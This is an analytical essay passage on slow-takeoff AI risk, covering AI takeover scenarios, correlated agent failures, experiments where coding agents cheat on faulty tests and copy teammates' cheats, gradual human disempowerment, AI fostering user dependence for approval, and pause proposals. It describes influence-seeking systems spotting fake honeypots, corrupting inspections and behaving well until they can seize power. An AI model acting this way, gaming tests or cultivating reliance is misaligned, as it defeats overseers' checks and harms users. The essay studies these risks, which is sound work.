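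Ngo answered that coordination looks difficult among systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy among systems about as powerful as countries. If he is right, a joint betrayal is unlikely in the early years of slow diffusion, when agents have the responsibilities of employees and contractors, and becomes more likely as their responsibilities grow. Ngo later lowered his confidence in the scenario because it was too vague. For instance, Christiano had not explained whether AI must control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure becomes irrecoverable.

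### Few warnings, and defences that have to know more

Christiano thinks slow diffusion may provide only small warnings. People deal with minor failures as they occur, which removes the systems that visibly misbehave early and leaves those that either behave well or are good at appearing to. Stronger measures are expensive, so governments will probably wait for a clear warning before taking them. But a society that is good at stopping small failures may never have a medium-sized one to serve as that warning.

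A capable AI that seeks influence also has little reason to cause a medium-sized failure. A modest theft would bring inspectors without giving the AI the power to resist them, so it does better to behave well until it can make a bid for power large enough to succeed.

This reasoning assumes that influence-seekers are patient and can judge their chances. Some would surely misjudge them, and such mistakes are most likely in a slow takeoff, because many systems of middling ability would be at work for years. The Claude incidents were small-scale warnings, and newer models misbehaved less. We would expect that improvement if Christiano's argument is right, but also if developers are fixing the problem.

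Christiano compares attempts to detect and remove influence-seekers to immune systems, and argues that such attempts work only while the defender knows more than the system it polices. For example, an inspector might leave a fake bank password where an agent can find it, to see whether the agent steals it. If the agent can tell that the password is fake, it will leave it alone, and the inspector will learn nothing about what it would do with a real one. An agent that can outthink its inspectors may even corrupt the inspection and use it to gain more influence.

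Once AI is more sophisticated than people, people will need other AI systems to inspect it, and training those systems raises the same problem. Slow progress gives defenders more time to build an advantage, but it is uncertain whether they could keep it.

### One fault in a thousand firms

The damage in Christiano's second part depends on systems failing together. Suppose that 1,000 firms each rely on an AI agent with a 1 percent chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, about 10 agents fail in a typical month, and the chance of 50 or more failing in the same month is less than one in a billion billion. Other firms can take over the work, and after three years the industry has about 360 failures to learn from.

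Now suppose that all the agents run on the same model, and that one hidden fault has a 1 percent chance each month of disabling every one of them. Each firm is as reliable as before. But the chance of escaping the fault for 36 months is 0.99^36, or about 0.70, which leaves about a 30 percent chance that all the agents will fail together within three years.

| How the agents fail | Average failures a month | Event | Chance within three years |
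|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 10 | 50 or more firms fail in one month | Practically zero |
| All through one shared fault | 10 | All 1,000 firms fail at once | 30 percent |
| In five groups of 200, each group with its own fault | 10 | At least one whole group fails | 84 percent |

Average reliability is the same in every case, so a regulator who looked only at that would miss the danger. With the shared fault, there is also a 70 percent chance of three years without a single failure, and firms would probably respond to that record by handing over more work. With five unrelated models, society would very likely get a warning from a medium-sized failure, which would usually leave 800 firms still working.

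Copies of one model can also make a bad decision look well checked. If three copies wrongly approve a payment because they share a blind spot, the approvals look to their owner like three independent checks. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that this kind of correlated failure can be indistinguishable from genuine agreement.

The example assumes the fault occurs at random, which is too optimistic if agents are seeking influence. Their monthly chance of failure might stay close to zero while society could still recover, then rise sharply once it couldn't, so their past reliability would be a poor guide to the future. Buying from several suppliers would also help less if agents from all of them had the same reason to act at the same moment.

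Programs from different companies can also fail together by reacting to one another. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

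Agents can also pick up misconduct from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming task in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents submitted correct code or reported the problem, while cheating agents wrote code that gave the faulty test the answer it expected.

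Of the agents that worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a file of its members' earlier code, and code that had passed the visible tests was labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The cheats in those files came from the teams themselves, so a problem that led one agent to cheat may have led its teammates to cheat even if they hadn't seen its code.

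In a more controlled experiment, Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the file. Adding one accepted cheat to a file that had none raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent in the same model, and from 17 to 58 percent in another. The effect is smaller than the first comparison suggests, but still large.

Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings worked less well once a cheat had been labeled "accepted." After an honest teammate warned against the cheat, 20 percent of agents cheated if it had no label, compared with 82 percent if it already had the "accepted" label.

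Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others.

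Copying explains only part of the cheating. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3 percent of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted, so most of the first 11 percent to cheat could not have copied it. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when the file was empty. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated.

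These results support one step in Christiano's story. Agents that mostly behave well alone can misbehave together, without a plan or any change in their training, and tests of single agents would not reveal it. But passing a faulty test is very different from seeking influence. None of these agents gained money or access, or waited for an opportunity to act.

Most of the evidence also comes from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only their notes. Cheating would presumably spread less among firms that use different models and keep separate records than within a team sharing one file.

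### Companies that trade mainly with one another

Before co-writing *TASRA*, Andrew Critch described a catastrophe that no single person or machine causes. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021), software companies sell a tool that recommends management decisions, and managers discover it can do most of their job. Firms that rely on it make decisions and close deals faster, so other firms have to follow. Automated firms also come to prefer one another as partners, because waiting for a person's approval slows every deal.

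In time, automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. Critch calls this a "production web". People receive cheap goods and generous severance pay, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed, and regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. Once the companies no longer need people, less and less of their activity benefits people. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive.

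Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up, and both versions end the same way as the original. He attributes this to competitive pressure, which has the same effect no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Correcting one agent or closing one company would therefore change little, and he recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as giving agents better goals.

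In Critch and Russell's revised version, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which they have learned by imitating human executives. The paper divides the story into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is helpful to its users.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand control to AI and to deal with others that have done the same.
3. People can't agree on when to slow down or stop.
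4. Once the automated companies can supply themselves, they have no economic reason to protect human well-being.

The early steps need no leap in ability and fit slow diffusion well. The last step is harder to believe, because an agent that really served a company's owners would not let them run out of food. Critch answers that the companies' true objectives are opaque and came from their early training, without anyone deliberately choosing them. His story therefore needs misaligned agents too, and competition explains why boards tolerate them. It also needs governments to give way, and Critch imagines them relaxing their rules for fear of falling behind and later finding that they can't shut the companies down without a civil war. All this is some way off, since no AI model in late 2026 met even Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

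### A lead that one company keeps

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that even a gradual takeoff could give one leader a decisive advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world, whether or not anyone used it. Many people instead expect a gradual takeoff to preserve a balance of power, because every leader would have rivals close behind.

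Kokotajlo claimed that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country with a 30-year lead in technology could have conquered everyone else. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. Technology companies often have leads of that length, and a company could keep its discoveries secret for a few years more easily than a whole economy could. He put the chance of a single project becoming able to take over at 30 percent or more.

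He later found a serious mistake in this argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company is 100 ideas ahead of a rival that finds 100 a year, which is a lead of one year. If the rival speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year and the company's lead grows to 150 ideas, its lead in time shrinks to about eight weeks. Similarly, two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart move further apart as they accelerate, but remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from public discoveries that help every company, the leader's advantage in time shrinks quickly.

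Kokotajlo concluded that wide distribution of progress, a large part of what makes a takeoff gradual, works strongly against a decisive lead. He still thought a company would probably gain one if it produced about 30 percent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The company could win control of a government without a war, through lobbying and political campaigns, perhaps after its own AI systems had taken control of the company. Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence in 2026 shows that AI companies do keep valuable knowledge from their rivals, but it isn't evidence of a lead that large. The review names a version of the second part of Christiano's story as the most plausible path to disaster.

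### Does a gradual catastrophe end in force?

Shulman argued in a comment on *What failure looks like* that Christiano's wording hid the violence in the story. By the time such a failure occurred, he wrote, any effective army would consist of robots, so AI systems with the wrong goals would end up with military force that people could not overcome. The news site Vox had summarised the essay without mentioning the violence, and had taken "influence" to mean persuasion.

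Christiano agreed that control of the military was a central example of influence, and that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he was reluctant to focus on robot armies. He thought failure would probably come before machines could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than by losing a straightforward war. He also worried that emphasising armies might make people think unity and stability were a lasting solution. Shulman accepted that AI might act earlier, but insisted that it would control the means of force by the end.

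The same point applies to the other stories. Critch's companies survive partly because people can't storm their well-defended factories, and Kokotajlo defines a decisive advantage as the power to take over the world. People can in principle reverse a gradual loss of control as long as soldiers and police would carry out an order to shut the systems down. Automating armies and police forces therefore matters far more than their share of the economy suggests. But command of the army would not be enough if shutting the systems down also cut off people's food and electricity.

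In 2019 Christiano thought the most likely outcome was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected perhaps about a year between things going wrong and a robot takeover. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He gave no percentage in that remark, so it is hard to tell how much his estimate has changed. A takeover that soon would not require a sudden leap in ability, because at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, models would improve a great deal in three years, and firms would be handing work to agents throughout.

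## How could people lose influence even if each AI does as it is told?

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. It could happen even if every AI system faithfully served its owner, whereas Christiano's and Critch's stories depend on systems that pursue the wrong goals. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues first released the argument in January 2025 and set it out in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

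### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the reasons institutions serve people at all. Some are explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice. Others are so ordinary that people rarely think of them as power. A company that treats its staff badly loses them to a rival. A government that ruins its citizens has less to tax, and if it orders soldiers to fire on a crowd, they may refuse. These institutions have to take some account of people because they can't run without their labour, money, consent or judgement, and AI could remove that dependence by doing the work instead.

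In the economy, earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks, and the displaced workers could usually move to tasks that machines did badly. AI may eventually compete with people at nearly all cognitive work, which would leave few such tasks to move to. As wages become a smaller share of all income, companies have less reason to cater to workers and more reason to cater to whoever has money, including other automated companies. Nobody has to intend this. When a manager replaces ten clerks with an agent to lower costs, the agent does exactly what the manager wanted.

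Culture has depended on people in a less obvious way. Until recently, people wrote every book and song and decided which ones to pass on. Many harmful ideas survived that process, but those that ruined everyone who held them tended to die out. If AI systems write much of what people read, choose who sees it and keep many of them company, an idea can spread because it holds attention, even if it harms its audience. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point for the whole process, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It also says that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust across whole societies, but the one work it cites for this dates from 2014, too early to provide much evidence of such effects. Kulveit and colleagues claim, more cautiously, that influence runs in every direction, with economic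 power shaping culture and politics, and cultural change altering both politics and the economy.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) points out that a government with oil income has less reason to look after its citizens, because it doesn't depend on their work for revenue. A government that got most of its revenue by taxing AI capital would be in a similar position. The paper also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments have spent heavily on subsidies and public jobs while giving citizens little say in how they are governed, so a population can be comfortable and still have very little influence.

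Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, which is encouraging for countries that enter the AI transition with strong institutions. But AI could reduce citizens' influence more than oil does. A government that can live on oil revenue instead of taxes still needs some of its citizens to staff its ministries and police force, and AI might remove that need as well.

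### Richer, with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered when their share of influence shrinks, even if they live better than before. Suppose that people control 90 of the 100 units of income in an economy, and that AI later raises the total to 2,000, of which people control 180. Their income has doubled, but their share has fallen from 90 percent to 9 percent.

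Absolute disempowerment begins when people can no longer get what they need. A small share of income can lead to it because the supply of some necessities doesn't grow with the economy. Land is the clearest example, and electricity may be another for some years. Whoever controls the other 91 percent of income could outbid people for both.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, so they might go on electing governments whose decisions hardly depended on the result. But relying on AI does not by itself show that people have lost influence. People routinely delegate decisions to doctors, pilots and pension funds, and they keep their power as long as they can change the objective, the rules or the person in charge. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic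 means of getting it back.

If AI puts people out of work, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another in this way may only move the problem. Citizens would come to depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for its revenue, and the payments would be only as secure as citizens' influence over the government. That influence depends on voting, which follows a public debate that AI increasingly writes and filters. The tax might still be well worth having, but people would rely more on elections while AI was weakening those too.

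None of these steps involves an AI system with its own aims. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treats this as the default outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI to its users, because people would hand over power voluntarily. This forecast is based on incentives, and nobody has yet observed the later stages because, in late 2026, most economies still depend on human labour and most governments on taxing it.

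### What goals of their own would add

If every AI does as it is told, people could tell it to protect their influence. This objection has some force, because faithful systems would be a great help to people who wanted to change course. They could warn their users where things were heading, help them agree on common rules and draft the laws they asked for. But they would not stop the competition by themselves, since each of ten faithful agents could correctly advise its own company to cut staff before the other nine did.

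They could not count on that help from influence-seeking systems of the kind Christiano describes. An agent that handled a company's public affairs might lobby against limits on agents, and its owner would probably be pleased, because those limits would cost the company money too. A system that ran a benefits office could make replacing it look more expensive than it would be, perhaps by keeping records in a form only it could use. Neither system would have to break a law or disobey an order. For years the same actions would serve both the system and its owner, so an investigator would find it very hard to tell whose interests explained a given decision.

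When people try to recover influence they have gradually lost to AI, they face inertia and commercial rivals even if the AI systems have no goals of their own. If the systems did have such goals, people would also face opposition from the same systems they needed to carry out the attempt.

A system might also exploit people's dependence on it. A system that pursues only its users' approval could do this without any plan to gain power. Research from 2026 has begun to show how.

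### Dependence in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales: whether the conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, whether the user was handing over moral judgements, and whether the user was handing over actions that ought to express their own values. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings came within one level, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

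Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1 percent of those about software. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before sending it. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

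The ratings measure potential, because the researchers could rarely see what people did afterwards. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 percent. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to come back and tell Claude.

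The researchers also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got better ratings than average. Approval fell below average where users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A developer that trained its models on such ratings could therefore unintentionally reward dependence. Anthropic's own preference model, which scores responses during training, neither encouraged nor discouraged dependence much in a test with 360 prompts designed to invite it.

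The problem also became more common among the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot explain the rise, which might reflect a change in who leaves ratings.

This is not the same as losing influence over an economy, since people who let Claude write their love letters can still vote and strike. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be connected through work. People will compete with others who use AI before they compete with autonomous agents. If those users produce more but put in less of their own judgement, important work could drift away from human values while people still held the jobs. That seems plausible, but the study gives it little direct support, because the rates were lowest in technical work. It does show that many people give up their judgement willingly. Anthropic reports that the users in these conversations asked Claude what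 to do and mostly accepted the answer, rather than being passively manipulated.

### An adviser that people stop checking

Even an AI that can only give advice may not be safe, because its user's freedom to ignore it can fade. Oberman (2026) models this mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. He gives the example of someone who starts asking an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver has the same goals but follows every turn and could not find the way alone.

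The model tracks the share of a user's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. In each round, the AI can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more reliant. Its reward is the user's approval, and more reliant users are assumed to approve more because they question the answers less. Encouraging reliance therefore lowers the AI's reward in the current round but raises it in every later round.

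In Oberman's numerical example, the user begins with no reliance. An answer that encourages it costs 0.1 units of approval and closes one hundredth of the gap between the user's present reliance and complete reliance. The first such answer therefore raises the share from 0 to 0.01, which earns an extra 0.01 units in each later round. Approval loses 5 percent of its value for every round the AI has to wait for it. Adding up the returns gives:

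| Length of session | Cost of the first such answer | Total return | Best strategy for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0.100 | 0.097 | Always give the most helpful answer |
| 16 rounds | 0.100 | 0.102 | Encourage some reliance |
| No limit | 0.100 | 0.190 | Encourage reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows about 47 percent of the advice unchecked |

If the session had no limit and approval lost only 1 percent of its value per round, the AI would continue until the share reached about 90 percent. The same system with the same reward is harmless in short sessions but harmful in long ones, so a test using brief conversations would find nothing wrong.

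A safety check at release would not help much either. Oberman considers a rule that no single message may shift the user's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance. Every message automatically passes, even as that level rises. A fixed ceiling on reliance would limit how much control the user could lose, and wiping the AI's memory often enough would remove its incentive to encourage reliance. Neither would undo the effects of advice already taken or restore skills that had faded through disuse.

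The numbers are illustrative, so sixteen rounds is not a danger point for any real product. The model also assumes that people either follow the advice or do what they would have done anyway. People often use good advice in a way this excludes. For example, a driver who hears an odd instruction may guess that there is traffic ahead and pick a third route. The assumption about approval fits the ratings Sharma and colleagues found, but those ratings don't establish that reliance caused the approval.

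The two papers disagree about what counts as a loss. Sharma and colleagues would not call people disempowered merely because they use satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars, since they still get where they want to go. Oberman measures power by what people could still secure if their adviser turned against them, and by that standard people who depend on satellite navigation have lost a good deal. Sharma and colleagues' view is surely sensible for someone choosing a route to work, but Oberman's is the better test for a ministry or an electorate that might one day have to overrule its advisers.

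### Would people let it happen?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a gradual path with a different ending. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, institutions may work smoothly throughout while serving people less and less. In hers they wear out. Manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage, and each makes the others worse, until society collapses under a shock that it could once have survived. She imagines an AI-driven cyberattack in 2040 that cuts off power on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, people who no longer trust any source of news cannot agree on what to do, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Decades of order and rising prosperity would be good evidence against Kasirzadeh's account, but they would be compatible with gradual disempowerment.

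Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for leaving out resistance. In his view, they include only feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as onlookers while society heads for disaster. History suggests that people fight back. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička thinks AI could produce a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on it. If governments do too little to soften its effects, he thinks it could also produce opposing movements of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. He expects the outcome to differ between the United States, Europe and China because their institutions would absorb the shock in different ways.

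The criticism about feedback is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her diagram of accumulating harm uses a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries, and she discusses a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. She also describes resistance, but none that works. Her scenario includes riots, and elsewhere in the paper citizens who resist surveillance get more of it in response.

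Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail because competition replaces those who hold out with those who don't. This is convincing for a single company that keeps its staff while its rivals automate, but much less so for resistance that binds all the rivals at once. The screenwriters' union, for example, negotiated the same limits on AI use with all the major studios, so none of them put itself at a disadvantage by agreeing. A law can do the same for a whole national market. The argument is stronger between countries than within one, because foreign companies may follow looser rules. Even then, a country that grows more slowly than its neighbours becomes poorer than they are but isn't replaced, unless the gap becomes a military one.

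Jedlička's examples also point to a weakness in his argument. The Luddites lost after the British government sent soldiers against them. The screenwriters won because the studios needed scripts and the writers could refuse to supply them. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and gradual disempowerment would remove that need. Resistance would be most effective early, when most people had lost little and had the least reason to join it.

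Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before people suddenly revolt. By then, they might have nothing left to withhold that employers or governments need, and Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-enhanced security forces could hold off a revolt. Slow diffusion makes resistance more likely to succeed, because employers and governments depend for longer on the people who might object.

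## Would a pause help?

A government can pause AI by stopping developers from training stronger models or releasing ones they have already trained, or by stopping firms and public offices from giving more tasks to agents. Most proposals concern training. If AI spreads slowly, a pause on training would miss much of the problem, because most of the slow failures develop after release, as people come to rely on existing systems.

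### Training, release and use

A pause on training limits how capable agents become. Influence-seeking systems would get no better at deceiving their inspectors, and a leading company could not extend its lead by training stronger models. But existing agents would stay in use and be given more work. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo argued that AI frozen at today's level would still bring a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years. During that time, even without better models, society could become too dependent on automation to recover from a correlated failure.

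A pause on release gives a developer time to study a new model and look for faults before thousands of firms adopt it. If training continues, though, the developer can use the new model in-house while everyone else works with an older one, which makes a lasting lead more likely. A pause on release also wouldn't address the risk from agents used inside AI companies. METR thinks such agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in early 2026.

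A pause on use would stop firms and offices from giving agents further responsibilities. A bank's agent could keep answering letters, but the bank could not let it start approving loans. Only this pause acts directly on Critch's production web and on gradual disempowerment, since both grow through delegation. It would be very hard to enforce because delegation happens in millions of workplaces, whereas large training runs need big data centres. A manager who signs whatever an agent recommends has also delegated the decision without changing anything on paper. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* comes closest to a workable version. It favours limits on computing power for AI research, plus a tax on deployment that depends on a model's capability. Such a tax could discourage delegation without an inspector having to judge each case.

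| What stops | Slow failures it acts on | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Training stronger models | Influence-seekers outgrowing their inspectors; one company's lasting lead | Firms rely more and more on existing agents |
| Releasing trained models | New faults reaching many firms at once | Developers use their best models in-house |
| Giving agents further tasks | Automated companies that trade with one another; gradual disempowerment; dependence that rules out recovery | Models keep improving |

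### MIRI's halt on training and research

The agreement MIRI proposed in November 2025 would stop the training of stronger models and some of the research behind it. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and other countries would join in response to benefits and pressure. Training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total would be illegal, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The 10^24 limit is low, since two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as many operations to train.

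To enforce the limit, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it at a monitored site. If a country outside the agreement raced ahead, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then escalate.

MIRI would also restrict research, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that today requires 243 times as much computing power. Eventually ordinary computers would be enough, and governments would have to monitor those too. MIRI dislikes banning research but sees no alternative. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills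 to do this research.

The halt would last until its members judged that AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. MIRI suggests they might require years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. They could also insist on progress against unemployment and the concentration of power.

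MIRI's practical reason for leaving existing AI in use is that it wants to halt training before anyone builds a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running. After that, governments would have to control use as well as training, which MIRI expects to be more invasive. Its plan therefore works best if the agents in use when the halt begins are fairly harmless. METR judged that Anthropic's models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk. But an agent that does no harm in one company's mailroom may do harm once ten thousand ministries and banks use it, and a halt lasting decades would leave time for its use to spread that widely.

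### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, allows much more development. According to the economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the plan has the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause the training of stronger models in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume training them in 2040.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains the mechanism in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side can audit. All new training stops while the governments negotiate. It then resumes under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate until the longer pause in 2035. Companies have to publish their research methods, but not the finished models. During the pause, vast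 numbers of expert-level AI systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

The plan allows the training pause to continue if alignment is still unsolved in 2040. Even so, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at about 15 percent, and he and his co-authors see only a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like the plan will happen.

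Alexander reports several reasons not to slow down further. One is that treaties decay. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors miss could also support a secret military project, which the AI Futures Project expects would need more than a decade to become decisive. Meanwhile, chips and methods would improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous system and nobody could verify a ban. Alexander adds that the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters continue during any delay and that safe superintelligence might reduce them, a reason the scenario's main text leaves out.

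A slow takeoff changes how much these reasons matter. A secret project becomes less worrying, because if a leader with nearly all the chips needs years to get far beyond human level, a project with 1.5 percent of them should need much longer. The decay of treaties becomes a bigger problem, because a treaty would have to hold for more years.

The estimate of more than a decade for a secret project may also be too high. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, cites evidence that the computing needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 1.5 percent of the leader's computing would match a frozen leader in about four years. Matching the leader would not yet give the project a decisive advantage, and Plan A includes measures to slow research on better methods. But Plan A also requires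 companies to publish the methods they find, so a secret project could use them without doing the research itself.

The AI Futures Project takes two alternatives to Plan A seriously. One is Plan S, a full stop that lasts several years while governments think about what to do next. According to the team's guidance, quoted in an outside reader's *Executive summary*, Plan S is better if the deal is stable and more capable AI would add little to safety research early on, and Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and more capable AI would help. The team leans towards Plan A because it thinks a full stop would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. The other alternative is "Plan A*", which a commenter proposed beneath the AI Futures Project's announcement. It would let research on methods continue but sharply restrict the supply of chips, which the commenter guessed could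 by itself gain 15 to 30 years. Since expert-level AI needs chips to do people's jobs, this variant would slow diffusion as well as takeoff. Neither Plan A nor MIRI's halt is intended to slow diffusion.

### A pause in training, a rush of use

Plan A would spread AI through the economy as quickly as seems safe. Broad diffusion is one of its four principles, along with buying time, openness about research and keeping progress reversible. Kokotajlo would like AI companies to automate other people's jobs first and their own last, the reverse of what he sees them doing. One of the smaller measures he recommends would slow takeoff and speed up diffusion by requiring AI companies to use 80 percent of their computing for customers and 20 percent for research.

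In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and governments later cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37 very few Americans still have paid work, and most people live on a payment from the state. Voters, politicians and journalists rely on AI forecasters to predict which policies will succeed.

By the reasoning of Kulveit and colleagues, this would erode human influence very quickly, because neither employers nor the state would depend on people's work. The guarded data centres do not help much. They can prevent an AI system from copying itself elsewhere, but they have to release its work, and a system that does most white-collar jobs and advises the electorate can influence people through that work.

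Kokotajlo's answer is competition and openness. Several companies in several countries would offer AI of about the same quality, and anyone could look up the values a company had trained into its models. This would make it harder for a single company to manipulate an election, or for anyone to give a model a hidden loyalty. But it would not restore the leverage people once had from being able to withhold something others needed.

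Reversibility is the other safeguard, and it works less well as people come to depend on AI. Kokotajlo worries that if the deal failed after years of building data centres, the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. The scenario therefore puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them, so that each owner would destroy its own first. Destroying them in 2030 might be an expensive nuisance, but by 2037 they would be doing much of the world's work, and losing them could cut off people's income and perhaps their food. A government might then be reluctant to destroy them, which would weaken the deal. Even if the training pause were faithfully observed, the plan would reach the dependence Christiano warned about within a few years.

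A reasonable reply might be that the alternative in the plan's scenario is superintelligence in 2030. Compared with that, a rich society with weak citizens and time to think looks like a good trade-off. In a slow takeoff the alternative is much less dire, so the trade-off is worse. The *Executive summary* praises the plan but calls for more discussion of what happens if AI improves more slowly than the plan assumes.

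### The danger that a training pause leaves

Gan's paper puts the difference between training and use into an equation. It gives the danger at any moment, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophic failure or loss of control, as

[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

Here F is capability, from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The term h(F) is the danger of using systems of that capability. The term k(F)·dF/dt is the danger of training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet, and it grows with the speed of progress, dF/dt. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

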